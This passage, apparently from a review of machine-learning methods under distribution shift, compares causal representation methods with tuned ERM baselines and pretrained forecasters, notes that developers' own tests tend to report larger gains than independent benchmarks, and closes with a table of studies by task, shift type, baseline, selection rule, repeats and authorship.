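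No study appears to have directly compared a large pretrained forecaster with a causal representation method. None of the 13 forecasters in the 2026 comparison is causal. Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, combine pretraining with causal models for a different purpose: they train a small network on 100,000 simulated causal systems to predict the effects of interventions. Its errors are comparable to those of simple linear models fitted to each dataset. The 2026 forecasting data would suit a direct comparison because anyone can rebuild them from public sources, but researchers would still have to add a shift that breaks a known spurious relation.

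### How the comparisons differ

Developers of causal methods usually report better results than independent benchmarks do. COGS, SYNC and DIOSC clearly beat ordinary baselines in their developers' own tests, though iCReN's lead in forecasting was small. None of these four methods appears in the benchmarks above, so their advantages could be real. But tuning the baseline less than the new method would also produce such gains, and ERM's scores on the same activity data have varied widely between papers.

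Repeated runs show how much a result depends on random starting weights and data splits, but not whether it would hold in another environment. Liu and colleagues' 15% improvement, for example, comes from five seeds but only one held-out place.

The next table compares the main studies. "Repeats" means random seeds or full repetitions of the search.

| Study | Task | Shift | Baseline | Selection rule | Repeats | Who ran it |
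|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Image classification | Natural and artificial | Tuned ERM, often with a larger network than before | Training or test environments | 3 | Two of IRM's developers |
| Gagnon-Audet and colleagues | Ten time-series tasks | Natural, plus reversed cues | Tuned ERM | Training or test environments | 3 | Includes developers of IB-ERM |
| Zhang and colleagues | Death in hospital | New region, plus added cues | Tuned ERM | Training regions or a separate environment | 5 | Independent group |
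| Liu and colleagues | Walking paths | New place, plus an added cue | ERM with the network's original settings | Several penalty weights reported | 5 | The method's developers |
| Napoli and Borin | Activity recognition | New dataset or phone position | Tuned ERM on four networks | Training environments | 3 | Independent group |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Forecasting | Later period | Classical, trained and pretrained models | Pretrained models used as released | 3 for models with random training | Independent group, no causal method |
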